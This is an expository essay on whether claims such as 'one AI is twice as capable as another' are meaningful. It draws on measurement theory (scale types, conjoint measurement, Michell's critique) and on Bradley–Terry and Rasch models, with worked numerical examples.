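# Do ratio claims about AI capability have content beyond the task outcomes they predict?

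## What is claimed when one AI is called twice as capable as another?

An AI system's capability is what it can do at full effort when someone has set it up properly. Researchers estimate it by giving the system tasks and recording the outcomes as successes, failures or scores. People often compare systems using ratio claims, such as that one system is twice as capable as another or that capability doubles every few months. It is unclear what someone who makes such a claim is committed to.

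A typical claim of this kind appeared in February 2026 in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News story that local radio stations carried. The correspondent, Rowland Manthorpe, wrote that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The figure came from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit institute that tests AI systems on software tasks, and it goes back to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's chart shows the time horizon doubling. As Manthorpe explained later in the story, this is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR (2026) described it more carefully as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Twice as good" is therefore an interpretation of "tasks twice as long", and it needs an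 argument. Other readers have drawn much larger conclusions, about things the chart does not measure. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take the chart as a sign that machines will soon do most of what skilled people do, and worriers who take it as evidence of the apocalypse.

Newer claims have the same form. Wu (2026), in *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that METR had evaluated the AI company Anthropic for about eleven weeks and found that its models may now be improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

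Part of the difficulty is measurement noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Understanding AI remarked at the time that everyone knew the model was better than its predecessors, but that it was hard to say how much better. More and harder tasks would narrow that range. A second difficulty would remain even if every measurement were perfect.

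### One test and several multiples

Suppose system A's true success rate on the tasks in a test is 90% and system B's is 95%. How many times better is B?

B succeeds at 95 tasks in 100 and A at 90, so by successes B is 1.06 times as good. By errors, B is twice as good, since it makes 5 where A makes 10. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 19 for B and 9 for A, so by odds B is 2.1 times as good. Other measures give other ratios. For example, if failures are independent, a customer who needs ten such tasks done in a row without a failure will get a finished job from A about 35% of the time and from B about 60% of the time, which makes B 1.7 times as good for that customer.

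All of these answers are correct arithmetic on the same facts, so someone who insists on 1.06 can still agree with someone who insists on 2.1 about the result of every task.

Whether we compare successes, errors or odds of success affects which advances look large. If one system scores 10% and another 20%, the second has twice as many successes and 2.25 times the odds, but its error rate is only down from 90% to 80%. Compared with a step from 90% to 95%, this step is much larger in successes, much smaller in errors, and about equal in odds. "Twice as capable" could refer to any of these measures or to something else, and speakers rarely specify which.

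### Scales and what they permit

Psychologists had this argument long before AI systems existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its members debated for seven years, in the end mostly about a scale of loudness, and never agreed. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless unless someone defined what it meant to add sensations together. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped devise the loudness scale, answered the committee in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how freely one can change the numbers without losing the information they represent.

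| Scale | What the numbers carry | Changes that do no harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity only | Swapping labels one for one | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates |
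| Ratio | All of these, and multiples | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight, periods of time |

The harmless changes are now called admissible transformations. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the simple example of length, which can be expressed in inches or centimetres, both equally legitimate.

Temperature shows why the distinction matters for multiples. In Celsius, a day at 20 degrees has twice the temperature reading of a day at 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. Neither ratio is a fact about the weather, because both scales have a zero that somebody chose for convenience. The kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, a physical limit. On that scale the two days are at 293 and 283, a ratio of about 1.04, and the ratio is the same in rankine or any other unit that starts from the same zero. Once physicists had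 such a scale, they could make claims about multiples of temperature that were right or wrong.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. Their example compares a day at 110 °F with one at 100 °F. The ratio of the temperatures is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in centigrade. They point out that if the choice of Fahrenheit were more than a convention, a meteorological experiment could tell the two scales apart, and that the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

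Ratios of differences can be meaningful on scales where ratios of values are not. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days at 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and centigrade. The claim that models are improving twice as fast as before also compares one rise with another, so an interval scale would be enough for it, whereas the claim that one model is twice as capable as another requires a scale with a true zero.

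Suppose someone assigns A a capability of 1 and B a capability of 2, along with a rule that turns these numbers into chances of success on tasks. If we square the numbers and adjust the rule so that it takes the square root first, every prediction stays the same, but B is now four times as capable as A. If we instead add 10 to both original numbers and adjust the rule to subtract it, the predictions again stay the same, but B is only 1.09 times as capable. Anyone who claims that B is literally twice as capable as A therefore needs a reason to reject the other scales.

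In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that what counts as AI capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it with. He draws on an approach that starts with a relation among systems, such as "is at least as capable as", and looks for numbers that represent it. That relation alone only orders the systems, so the squared numbers represent it as well as the originals do. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) asks whether versions of a proposed scale of AI ability differ only in their unit, as kelvin and rankine do, or also in their zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

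Statisticians have long, and rightly, criticized Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, describe a reception where guests received numbered raffle tickets at the door. The winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her ticket, treating the number as a label, then said that the room didn't seem to hold 126 people, treating it as a count. Both uses were correct. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that the data alone don't determine the scale type, which depends on the question someone asks and what else that person knows. They also object that the technical sense of "meaningful" is much narrower than the ordinary one. Suppes and Zinnes partly concede this point, allowing that their definition may state a necessary but not sufficient condition.

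This example gives ratio claims about AI only limited support. The guest could treat 126 as a count because she knew that the organisers had handed out the tickets in order, starting from 1. Someone who treats a capability number as a ratio needs a similar fact about the world. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend checking, after an analysis, whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale that the conclusion requires.

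### The score and the ability behind it

A test score already permits ratios. If B solves 60 tasks and A solves 40, B solves 1.5 times as many, and no change of unit will alter that. Stevens called counting the foremost of the ratio scales, though Velleman and Wilkinson note that percentages fit his scheme less neatly because they have a maximum as well as a minimum. It is harder to justify going from "solved 1.5 times as many of these tasks" to "is 1.5 times as good at this sort of task".

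Ratios between two systems' results depend partly on which tasks the test's author chose, so they can change even when the systems don't. In the earlier example, A solved 90 of 100 tasks and B solved 95. If we remove 80 tasks that both systems solved, A has solved 10 of the remaining 20 and B has solved 15, so B now has 1.5 times A's successes and three times its odds of success. If we instead keep the original 100 tasks and add 100 that neither system can solve, B's errors go from half of A's to 105 against A's 110.

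One can close the gap by defining capability in terms of scores. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has assumed a theory of what capability is, usually without saying so. They say most AI evaluations assume what psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error, and a system's capability is its average true score over the questions. Under that theory, B is 1.06 times as capable as A, but only on that set of questions.

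Other theories treat a score as evidence of an underlying ability. In item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, each system has a latent ability, a number that researchers can't observe directly but infer from the pattern of its successes and failures. Each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Jo and Wilson point out that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal ability estimates, because one model may have missed questions with higher discrimination than the other did. If equal scores can go with unequal abilities, the ratio of two systems' scores need not equal the ratio of their abilities.

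*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, estimates one latent capability number per model from many benchmarks and states that the scale has "an arbitrary origin and unit". This doesn't harm the index, but it means that a model at 4 is not twice as capable as a model at 2, since the same two models could have been placed at 14 and 12. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) records a wider disagreement among specialists. Some hold that it is meaningful to say that one student has twice another's odds of answering a class of questions correctly. Others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model.

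### Capability and performance

A ratio claim is about capability, so it requires a further inference from the 90% and the 95%, which measure how the systems performed when run in a particular way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between performance and capability to the cognitive sciences, where Noam Chomsky separated competence, the underlying capacity, from its expression on a given occasion and under given constraints. For example, a language model may fail a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs because it cannot produce an answer in the required format, but may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

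A failure can also have several possible causes. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) considers an agent that might fail a task because it does not grasp that hidden objects persist, because it has a poor memory, or because it navigates badly. The failure alone does not show which cause is responsible, so it is a poor guide to what the agent will do on the next task. Jo and Wilson add that AI systems' performance varies systematically with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context. If a better prompt would raise A's score from 90% to 94%, then much of B's apparent lead was due to the prompt.

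*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a philosophical definition from Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". This is a sensible definition, and it makes capability depend on what would happen as well as what did. It gives us a list of things that a system can do. If B's list contains everything on A's and more, B is more capable. But to say that B is twice as capable, we need some way of weighing the lists, and the definition doesn't provide one.

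### Observed outcomes and possible outcomes

The question whether ratio claims have content beyond task outcomes is therefore really a pair of questions, and it helps to keep them apart.

Someone who says that B is twice as capable as A may only be summarising a test, in which case it would be better to give the scores. Or the speaker may be predicting how the systems will perform on tasks that nobody has yet given to either. That prediction can turn out false, so on this reading the ratio claim goes beyond the outcomes already observed.

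Does a ratio claim have content beyond all possible task outcomes? Imagine a complete record of every task that anyone could set, with each system's chance of success at it under every reasonable setup. Two people accept every entry, but one says that B is twice as capable as A and the other says three times. Could one of them still be wrong about something?

The ratio may be shorthand for part of the record. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a "stable performance pattern", which would fit this reading. The ratio may instead be a convention, in which case the two readers have only chosen different units, as one might choose odds over error rates. The record may have a structure that singles out one ratio, as it would if B had twice A's odds of success on every task. Capability may be a real quantity that produces the outcomes,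 in which case the ratio is a further fact and the record is evidence about it. Or "capability" may cover too many different things for any multiple of it to make sense, however good the particular measures are.

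## What would have to be true for capability to come in multiples?

Two one-metre rods laid end to end reach exactly as far as a two-metre rod. Anyone can check this without a ruler, and it gives "twice as long" its meaning. There is no such check for "twice as capable". The representational theory of measurement addresses what one would require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes it as the most influential mathematical theory of measurement to date. On this theory, measuring something means finding numbers whose relations (greater than, sum of) mirror relations among the things themselves (longer than, joined end to end).

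### How length gets its ratios

We can do two things with rods before we have any numbers. We can put them side by side to see which sticks out, and we can join them end to end to make a longer one. Measurement theorists call the joining concatenation. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list what has to be true of these operations:

- The order in which we join rods makes no difference to the total length, and neither does the grouping.
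- If one rod is at least as long as another, it remains so after we add the same rod to both.
- A rod joined to a copy of itself is longer than the rod alone.
- Enough copies of any short rod, joined together, will match or outreach any long one. This is the Archimedean condition.
- Whenever one rod is longer than another, some third rod is short enough to fit inside the gap.

Mathematicians have proved a representation theorem from these conditions, which says that every rod can be given a positive number so that longer rods get larger numbers and a joined rod gets the sum of its parts' numbers. A uniqueness theorem adds that any two such assignments differ only by a multiplicative factor, so the numbers form a ratio scale (Narens and Luce, 1986).

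If the metre rod gets the number 1, two of them in a row must get 2, and three must get 3. Any other rod falls between two of these totals, and using shorter rods narrows the gap as far as we like. Giving the metre rod 3.28 instead multiplies all the numbers by 3.28. But squaring all the numbers breaks the rule about sums, because two rods numbered 1 would make a joined rod numbered 4 instead of 2. Concatenation therefore rules out squaring for length, whereas nothing ruled it out for the capability numbers of A and B.

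We could keep the squared numbers by using a more complicated rule for combining them. The longer rod would then have four times the number of the shorter one, yet it would still match two copies of the shorter one laid end to end. The ratio expresses that fact, which depends on how we join things as well as on the things themselves. For example, two equal resistors have twice the resistance of one if we connect them in series and half of it if we connect them in parallel.

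The physicist Norman Campbell, an influential member of the British Association committee on sensation, thought that every measurement had to rest on an operation of this kind. Some quantities, such as density, have no such operation of their own. Two pieces of lead are no denser together than apart, but we can measure density by dividing mass by volume, both of which add up. Campbell concluded that psychologists had no such operation to rely on and therefore no measurement.

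The representational theory no longer dominates the philosophy of measurement as it once did. *Beyond the Metrological Viewpoint* (Baccelli 2018) traces this partly to the complaint that the theory poorly describes what scientists do when they measure, and replies that it was never meant to describe procedures. The theory concerns what must be true for the numbers to carry information, and a ratio claim about AI leaves that open.

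### Several copies of one system

The obvious counterpart to joining rods is running several copies of an AI system on the same task. If the copies' attempts are independent and a perfect checker picks out a success whenever there is one, two copies of a system that succeeds half the time will both fail a quarter of the time. Together they succeed 75% of the time, so the second copy triples the odds of success, from 1:1 to 3:1. A second copy multiplies the odds by only 2.1 for a system that succeeds 10% of the time, but by 11 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. In general, the second copy multiplies the odds by 1 + 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate of one copy, so doubling the number of copies doesn't multiply the odds by a constant.

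A logarithmic scale does fit, because when attempts are independent, the chances of failure multiply and their logarithms add. If we score each system by −ln(1 − *p*), two copies score exactly twice as much as one. Luce and Suppes discuss the same transformation for combining independent events. The system at 50% scores 0.69 and the system at 10% scores 0.105, so the better one is equivalent to about 6.6 copies of the other. On a single task, under these assumptions, this ratio is as valid as a ratio of two lengths.

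The difficulty comes with the next task. Suppose B has three times A's odds of success on everything:

| Task | A succeeds | B succeeds | Copies of A that B is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 96.4% | 1.4 |
| Medium | 50% | 75% | 2.0 |
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 2.7 |

On even harder tasks the last column approaches 3, and on even easier ones it approaches 1. Another pair of systems might have a 2 in the last column on every task. For them, "worth two copies" would be a reasonable sense of "twice as capable", but their odds ratio would vary from task to task. Which of these patterns real systems follow, if either, is an empirical question.

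The comparison with rods also depends on attempts being independent and on having a checker that can identify correct answers. Suppose A always solves one half of the tasks on a test and never the other half, while B has a 50% chance on every task. Both score 50%. If we add a copy of A to each, the pair of As still scores 50%, because the new copy solves only what the first already solved, but B and A together score 75%. By contrast, two rods of equal length stay equal when we add the same rod to both, and a rod joined to its copy is always longer than the rod alone. Without a checker, a second copy may add nothing even when attempts are independent, since a user with two conflicting answers has to guess which is right.

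The Archimedean condition can also fail. A system with a one-in-a-million chance at a task needs about 690,000 copies to match a system with a 50% chance, so the ratio between them is large but finite. If the first system has no chance at all, no number of copies is enough, and the ratio is undefined.

People can also combine AI systems by dividing a job among them or by having one review another's work. Each operation would need the same checks. The two could give different multiples for the same pair of systems, as connecting resistors in series and in parallel can.

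### Measuring without joining anything

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published additive conjoint measurement, a way of measuring that needs no concatenation. The economist Gérard Debreu had reached a similar result in 1960. The method applies when two factors jointly affect a third thing that we can put in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of temperature and pressure, which we can measure through their joint effect on the volume of a gas.

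In computing, C. J. van Rijsbergen has already used the method to derive measures of how well a search system works from two factors, recall (how many of the relevant documents it finds) and precision (how many of the documents it finds are relevant). *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021) places his work at the start of a line of research into which search evaluation measures reach an interval scale.

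For AI capability, the two factors could be the system and the difficulty of the task, and the thing we put in order would be the success rate. Here is an invented example with three systems:

| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| System B | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| System C | 90% | 80% | 65% |

We want to know whether we can give each system an ability score and each group of tasks an easiness score so that their sums put all nine results in the right order. Only the order matters, so the disagreement about which measure to use doesn't affect the answer. Success rates and odds put the results in the same order, and error rates reverse it.

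The table has to meet a condition called single cancellation, or independence. If C does better than B on easy tasks, it must also do better on medium and hard ones, and if easy tasks are easier than hard ones for A, they must also be easier for B and C. The table meets this condition, but Luce and Suppes point out that it isn't enough. If we plotted one line per system, single cancellation would guarantee only that the lines never cross, not that we could make them parallel by stretching the axes.

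Double cancellation is more demanding. In the table, B does better on hard tasks (45%) than A does on medium ones (40%), so if scores add, B's lead over A must outweigh the step from medium to hard. C does better on medium tasks (80%) than B does on easy ones (75%), so C's lead over B must outweigh the step from easy to medium. Together, these imply that C's lead over A must outweigh the step from easy to hard. C should therefore do better on hard tasks than A does on easy ones, and it does, by 65% to 60%.

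Let the ability scores be *a*, *b* and *c*, and the easiness of the tasks be *e*, *m* and *h*. The observations are that *b* + *h* > *a* + *m* and *c* + *m* > *b* + *e*. Adding these inequalities and cancelling *b* and *m* gives *c* + *h* > *a* + *e*.

Suppose C had succeeded on only 55% of hard tasks. The order of difficulty of the tasks would still be the same for every system, and the order of the systems would still be the same on every group of tasks. But no set of scores for systems and tasks would have sums in the same order as the success rates. Double cancellation is therefore a test that real data can fail.

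The original table passes. Ability scores of 0, 4 and 9 for A, B and C, with easiness scores of 6, 2 and 0, reproduce the order of all nine results, including the tie at 60%. So do ability scores of 0, 5 and 13 with easiness scores of 9, 4 and 0. C's lead over B is 1.25 times B's lead over A in the first set and 1.6 times in the second, so a table this small can't settle even the relative size of the gaps. More systems and more levels of difficulty narrow the range of scores that fit, and under Luce and Tukey's full conditions, which require levels dense enough to match any gap, the scores form an interval scale. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* addresses the separate problem of how far a finite set of comparisons fixes the scores.

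### From differences to ratios

An interval scale gives us differences between systems, and one way to turn these into ratios is to exponentiate. If we raise 2 to the power of each score, sums become products. Success then depends on ability multiplied by easiness, or equivalently on ability divided by difficulty, and a lead of one point becomes a factor of two.

But the size of a point was arbitrary. If we divide the ability scores 0, 4 and 9 by 4, we get 0, 1 and 2.25, and raising 2 to each of these makes B twice as capable as A. If we divide by 2 instead, B is four times as capable as A. Both versions reproduce every comparison in the table, as long as we rescale the easiness scores in the same way. Luce and Suppes state the general result that a multiplicative scale of this kind is unique except for the choice of a unit and a power. We can therefore make B's multiple of A any number above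 1. This choice doesn't affect whether B's multiple of A is larger or smaller than C's multiple of B, but we could already tell that from the differences.

Physicists have solved the same problem. The mass of an object depends on its volume and its material, and conjoint measurement alone would not determine the power to which volume is raised. But we can also add volumes together. If one litre of a liquid balances two litres of another, and three litres of the first balance six of the second, then four litres balance eight. Luce and Suppes call this a distribution law, and explain that where it holds, the conjoint scale of volume must be a power of the ordinary one. Physicists can then set the power to 1, so that mass is volume times density. A similar solution for AI capability would need a quantity we can already add, such as working time or computing power, and a law relating it to success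 on tasks.

### Michell's charge against psychometrics

Conjoint measurement lets data count against the claim that an attribute is a quantity. The psychologist Joel Michell has long complained that his colleagues don't use it. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) distinguishes the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of building procedures to measure it. *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (Michell, 2000) argues that psychometrics, the science of mental testing, is a pathology of science because its practitioners accepted the hypothesis that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing it, and then ignored the omission.

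The charge rests on the difference between order and quantity. An attribute is ordered if its levels can be ranked. It is a quantity only if, in addition, each higher level equals a lower one plus some third level, and these additions obey the same laws as adding lengths. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, grants that psychological theories sometimes explain why one test question is harder than another, but says that no theory identifies what would make one question require exactly double the ability of another. He also shows that evidence of quantity comes from comparing an abler person on a harder question with a less able person on an easier one, such as B on hard tasks with A on medium ones in the table above. Order alone determines the outcomes of the other comparisons.

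Michell also points to a paradox in item response models. If testers could remove every source of random error, each person would correctly answer every question up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. These results would rank people but give no distances between them, so better data would yield less measurement. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze and finds that they vanish when the haze clears. In his view, the apparent distances come from the shape the model assumes for the error distribution.

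The main reply is Borsboom and Mellenbergh's *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). It accepts much of the criticism of older methods that simply add up scores, but argues that item response models are tested, since researchers often reject them for failing to fit the data. Such a test always bears on several assumptions at once (that there is a single ability, that success rises with it along a certain curve, and that it is a quantity), but so do tests elsewhere in science. The paper also argues that someone who believes an ability is real need not insist on double cancellation. A badly written question might be harder than another for the ablest people, because it leads them to over-complicate their answers, but easier for everyone else. That would break the additive pattern without showing that ability is not a quantity.

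Michell (2004) replies in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models. In the textbooks he examined, when a model fails to fit, the authors suspect every assumption except that the attribute is quantitative, and test-makers discard the questions that fit badly. He adds that these models can fit data from merely ordinal attributes well. Cancellation tests could at least partly distinguish those attributes from quantitative ones.

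Another objection is that cancellation tests are too strict. According to *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, any procedure will fail them given enough data, because no behaviour depends on one trait alone. This is a fair point about exact tests, but it is still necessary to check how large and how systematic the violations are.

Michell has the stronger argument about ratio claims. Borsboom and Mellenbergh may well be right that a quantity could exist without producing an additive pattern. But unless we know the curve that connects ability with success, squared abilities predict the results just as well as the original ones, and we can't work out which multiple is correct just by believing that ability is real.

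AI researchers have one advantage over psychologists. Borsboom and Mellenbergh note that the older theory of test scores relies on imagining that a person takes the same test over and over, which is impossible in practice. Researchers can repeatedly restart an AI model from the same state, so they can estimate its success rate on a single task directly. That makes it easier to fill in a table and test for cancellation, but the paradox about error remains. A model set up to give the same answer every time will either always or never succeed on a given task, so its success rate on "hard tasks" only reflects which tasks somebody put in the group.

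### Which conditions AI capability could meet

In his proposal for a measurement theory of AI, Perrier asks which of these conditions might hold. He suggests that if the relation "at least as capable as" is transitive and consistent across repeated tests on a given set of tasks, one might be able to prove that an ordinal or interval scale exists. Transitivity means that if A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C.

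Even this much is uncertain. Perrier warns that a system may excel at some tasks and lag at others, so that a single scale of capability might not exist. The order may be incomplete, with some pairs of systems for which neither is the more capable overall. Or it may run in a circle, as it can if we call one system more capable when it wins on most kinds of task:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
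| System A | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| System B | 60% | 30% | 90% |
| System C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

A beats B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and law, and C beats A on mathematics and law. No numbers can represent this circular relation, even as a ranking. Single cancellation also fails, because which system does better depends on the kind of task. Averaging the scores makes all three systems equal at 60%, but the result depends on how much weight we give each subject.

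Perrier suggests representing such cases with partial or multi-dimensional orderings. He also warns that a system that continues to learn, unlike a rod, may change while someone is measuring it. He mentions conjoint measurement as a possible tool for trade-offs between performance and efficiency, but doesn't apply it to data.

He classifies scales cautiously. He lists leaderboard rankings as ordinal and a hypothetical capability score from an item response model as interval. His example of additivity is resource use, where the total for several sub-tasks might be the sum of what each one uses.

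Perrier also suggests that anyone making a measurement claim should declare the objects and relations being measured, the number system, the mapping from the former to the latter, and the admissible transformations. For "B is twice as capable as A", the only admissible transformations would be changes of unit, and the relations among systems would have to justify that restriction. Perrier offers no such relations for capability. His examples of ratio scales are training time, energy consumption and parameter count, which describe what a system consumes or contains.

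## Do win rates and success odds give real ratios of ability?

The Bradley–Terry model gives "twice as strong" an exact meaning for players who compete in pairs. It assigns each player a positive number called a strength, and a player of strength *a* beats a player of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A player twice as strong as an opponent therefore wins two times in three. Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Leaderboards now use it to rank chatbots based on which of two answers people prefer.

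### From win rates to strengths

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen arguments for this formula. The statistician I. J. Good gave one of them in 1955, starting from the rule that odds multiply. If A's odds of beating B are 2:1 and B's odds of beating C are 2:1, then A's odds of beating C are 4:1.

To derive the formula, we can pick any player R as a reference and define each player's strength as their odds of beating R. Call A's strength *a* and B's strength *b*. By the rule, A's odds against B are A's odds against R, which are *a*, multiplied by R's odds against B, which are 1/*b*. A's odds against B are therefore *a*/*b*, so A beats B with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*).

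If we double *a*, the odds go from *a*/*b* to 2*a*/*b*, so they double against every opponent. Choosing a different reference player multiplies all the strengths by the same number, just as switching from metres to feet does with lengths. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), which treats machine-learning algorithms as the players, fixes the scale by making the strengths add up to 1. There is also a true zero, since a player of strength 0 would lose to everybody, so strength so far looks like a ratio scale.

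The rule about odds can fail. Suppose F beats G in two thirds of their games and G beats H in two thirds of theirs. F should then beat H in 80%. If F beats H in only 60%, no set of strengths fits all three results, and "F is twice as strong as G" has no clear meaning among these players. Hamilton and colleagues describe an argument by Thomas Jech that the rule is the only correct way to compare players who have never met, and remark that this "seems a little bold". Jech's argument gives a way to estimate F's odds against H from their games with G, but the actual odds may differ when F and H meet.

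### Elo ratings

Arpad Elo devised the ratings that chess players use. In their modern form, a player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of their Bradley–Terry strength, plus a constant. Multiplying strength by ten adds 400 points, and doubling it adds about 120. A player who is 120 points ahead can expect to score 67% (counting a draw as half a win), whether the two players are beginners or grandmasters.

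The ratio of two chess ratings has no fixed meaning. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating, 2882, is twice 1441, and the Elo formula puts his odds against a player rated 1441 at about 4,000:1. A player rated 1200 also has twice the rating of a player rated 600, but the odds there are only 32:1. The scale's zero point is also arbitrary. If the chess federation added 1,000 points to everybody's rating, every prediction would stay the same, but Carlsen's peak would go from 2 times the other player's rating to 1.6 times.

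Likewise, if a chatbot leaderboard of this kind lists one model at 1400 and another at 1520, the second model's odds of beating any given rival are about twice the first's, as long as the formula fits the votes. The second rating is also 9% higher than the first, but that percentage carries no information.

### Tasks as opponents

Most tests of AI have no opponent, but we can treat each task as one, so that the system wins if it succeeds and loses if it fails. In the Rasch model, a system with ability *a* has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *d*) of succeeding at a task with difficulty *d*. Georg Rasch published the model in 1960 for tests of reading and other attainments. Hamilton and colleagues show that it is the Bradley–Terry formula with task difficulty in place of the opponent's strength.

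Psychometricians usually set the log-odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty, measured in logits. As *The Length of a Logit* explains, an increase of one logit multiplies the odds by 2.718 everywhere on the scale. Doubling the odds takes an increase of about 0.69 logits.

Suppose B has twice A's ability in this sense:

| A succeeds | B succeeds | B's successes for each of A's | B's failures for each of A's |
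|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1.01 | 0.50 |

To get the second row, we convert 10% into odds of 1:9, double them to 2:9, and convert back to 2/11, or 18.2%. Doubling the odds almost doubles the number of successes on very hard tasks and almost halves the number of failures on very easy ones.

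### One multiplier for every task

This ratio has content that tests can refute. If we know A's success rate on each of 100 tasks, the claim that B has twice A's odds predicts B's success rate on all 100. It also predicts how B will compare with A on tasks not yet written. If B succeeded 98% of the time where A succeeds 90% of the time, B's odds there would be 5.4 times A's, and the claim would be false.

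We can check this without estimating how difficult any task is. The psychologist David Andrich pointed out in 1978 that we can look only at the tasks that exactly one of the two systems solved. If B has twice A's odds, and the two systems' results on a given task are independent, B should have solved two thirds of these tasks, whether they are hard or easy. In the 10% row of the table, B succeeds alone 16.4% of the time and A alone 8.2%. In the 90% row, the figures are 9.5% and 4.7%.

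The test is stricter than the cancellation conditions of conjoint measurement, and the three invented systems that passed double cancellation earlier would fail it. System B succeeded on 75%, 60% and 45% of easy, medium and hard tasks, and system A on 60%, 40% and 20%. B's odds of success were therefore 2 times A's on easy tasks, 2.25 times on medium ones and 3.3 times on hard ones, so no single ratio describes B's advantage.

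The ratio between two real AI systems' odds of success appears to stay fairly constant as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. It compared two ways of predicting success from the time a task takes a skilled person. In one, each system's log-odds of success fall at their own rate as tasks get longer. In the other, all the systems share one rate, so the ratio of any two systems' odds is the same on short tasks as on long ones. The shared rate predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

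This is good evidence that a single multiplier is a useful approximation, but it doesn't show that the multiplier is exactly constant. Estimating 26 separate rates adds noise, so a shared rate could predict better even if the true rates differed somewhat. The comparison also uses averages over tasks of similar length. When Nguyen and Fithian gave each task its own difficulty, they still allowed for extra similarity among a system's repeated attempts at the same task, because ability and difficulty are "not a complete summary" of how the system and the task interact. A system can be unusually good or bad at a particular task for its level of ability. If tasks also differ in discrimination, the same gain in ability will multiply the odds of success by more on some tasks than on others.

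If the multiplier held perfectly, "B has twice A's odds on every task" would be a strong claim that went well beyond the outcomes anyone had observed. But it would still be a claim about outcomes. Someone with a complete record of both systems' chances of success on every possible task could calculate the number 2 from that record alone, so the number would add no information to it.

### Changing the power

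We can also ask whether the complete record forces us to call this ratio "twice the ability". It doesn't. We can square all the strengths and difficulties, as we did earlier with the capability numbers of A and B, if the formula then takes square roots first:

√*a*/(√*a* + √*d*)

B then has four times A's ability, and every prediction stays the same. A power of 0.5 makes the multiple 1.41, and a power of 3.32 makes it 10. Conjoint measurement left the same freedom to choose the power.

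Suppose B has 2:1 odds against A, and D has 2:1 odds against C. A uniform multiplier requires B's multiple of A to equal D's multiple of C. The only scales that always meet this requirement are the Bradley–Terry strengths and their powers, so it rules out Elo ratings and success rates but leaves the choice of power open.

One reason to leave the power at 1 is simplicity. Hamilton and colleagues set out some natural conditions for a formula that turns two strengths into a chance of winning. For example, equal players should each win half the time, and a player whose strength grows without limit should become certain to win. They find that *a*/(*a* + *b*) meets these conditions with the fewest arithmetic operations, one addition and one division. That's a good reason to use the formula, but it isn't evidence about how much ability a system has.

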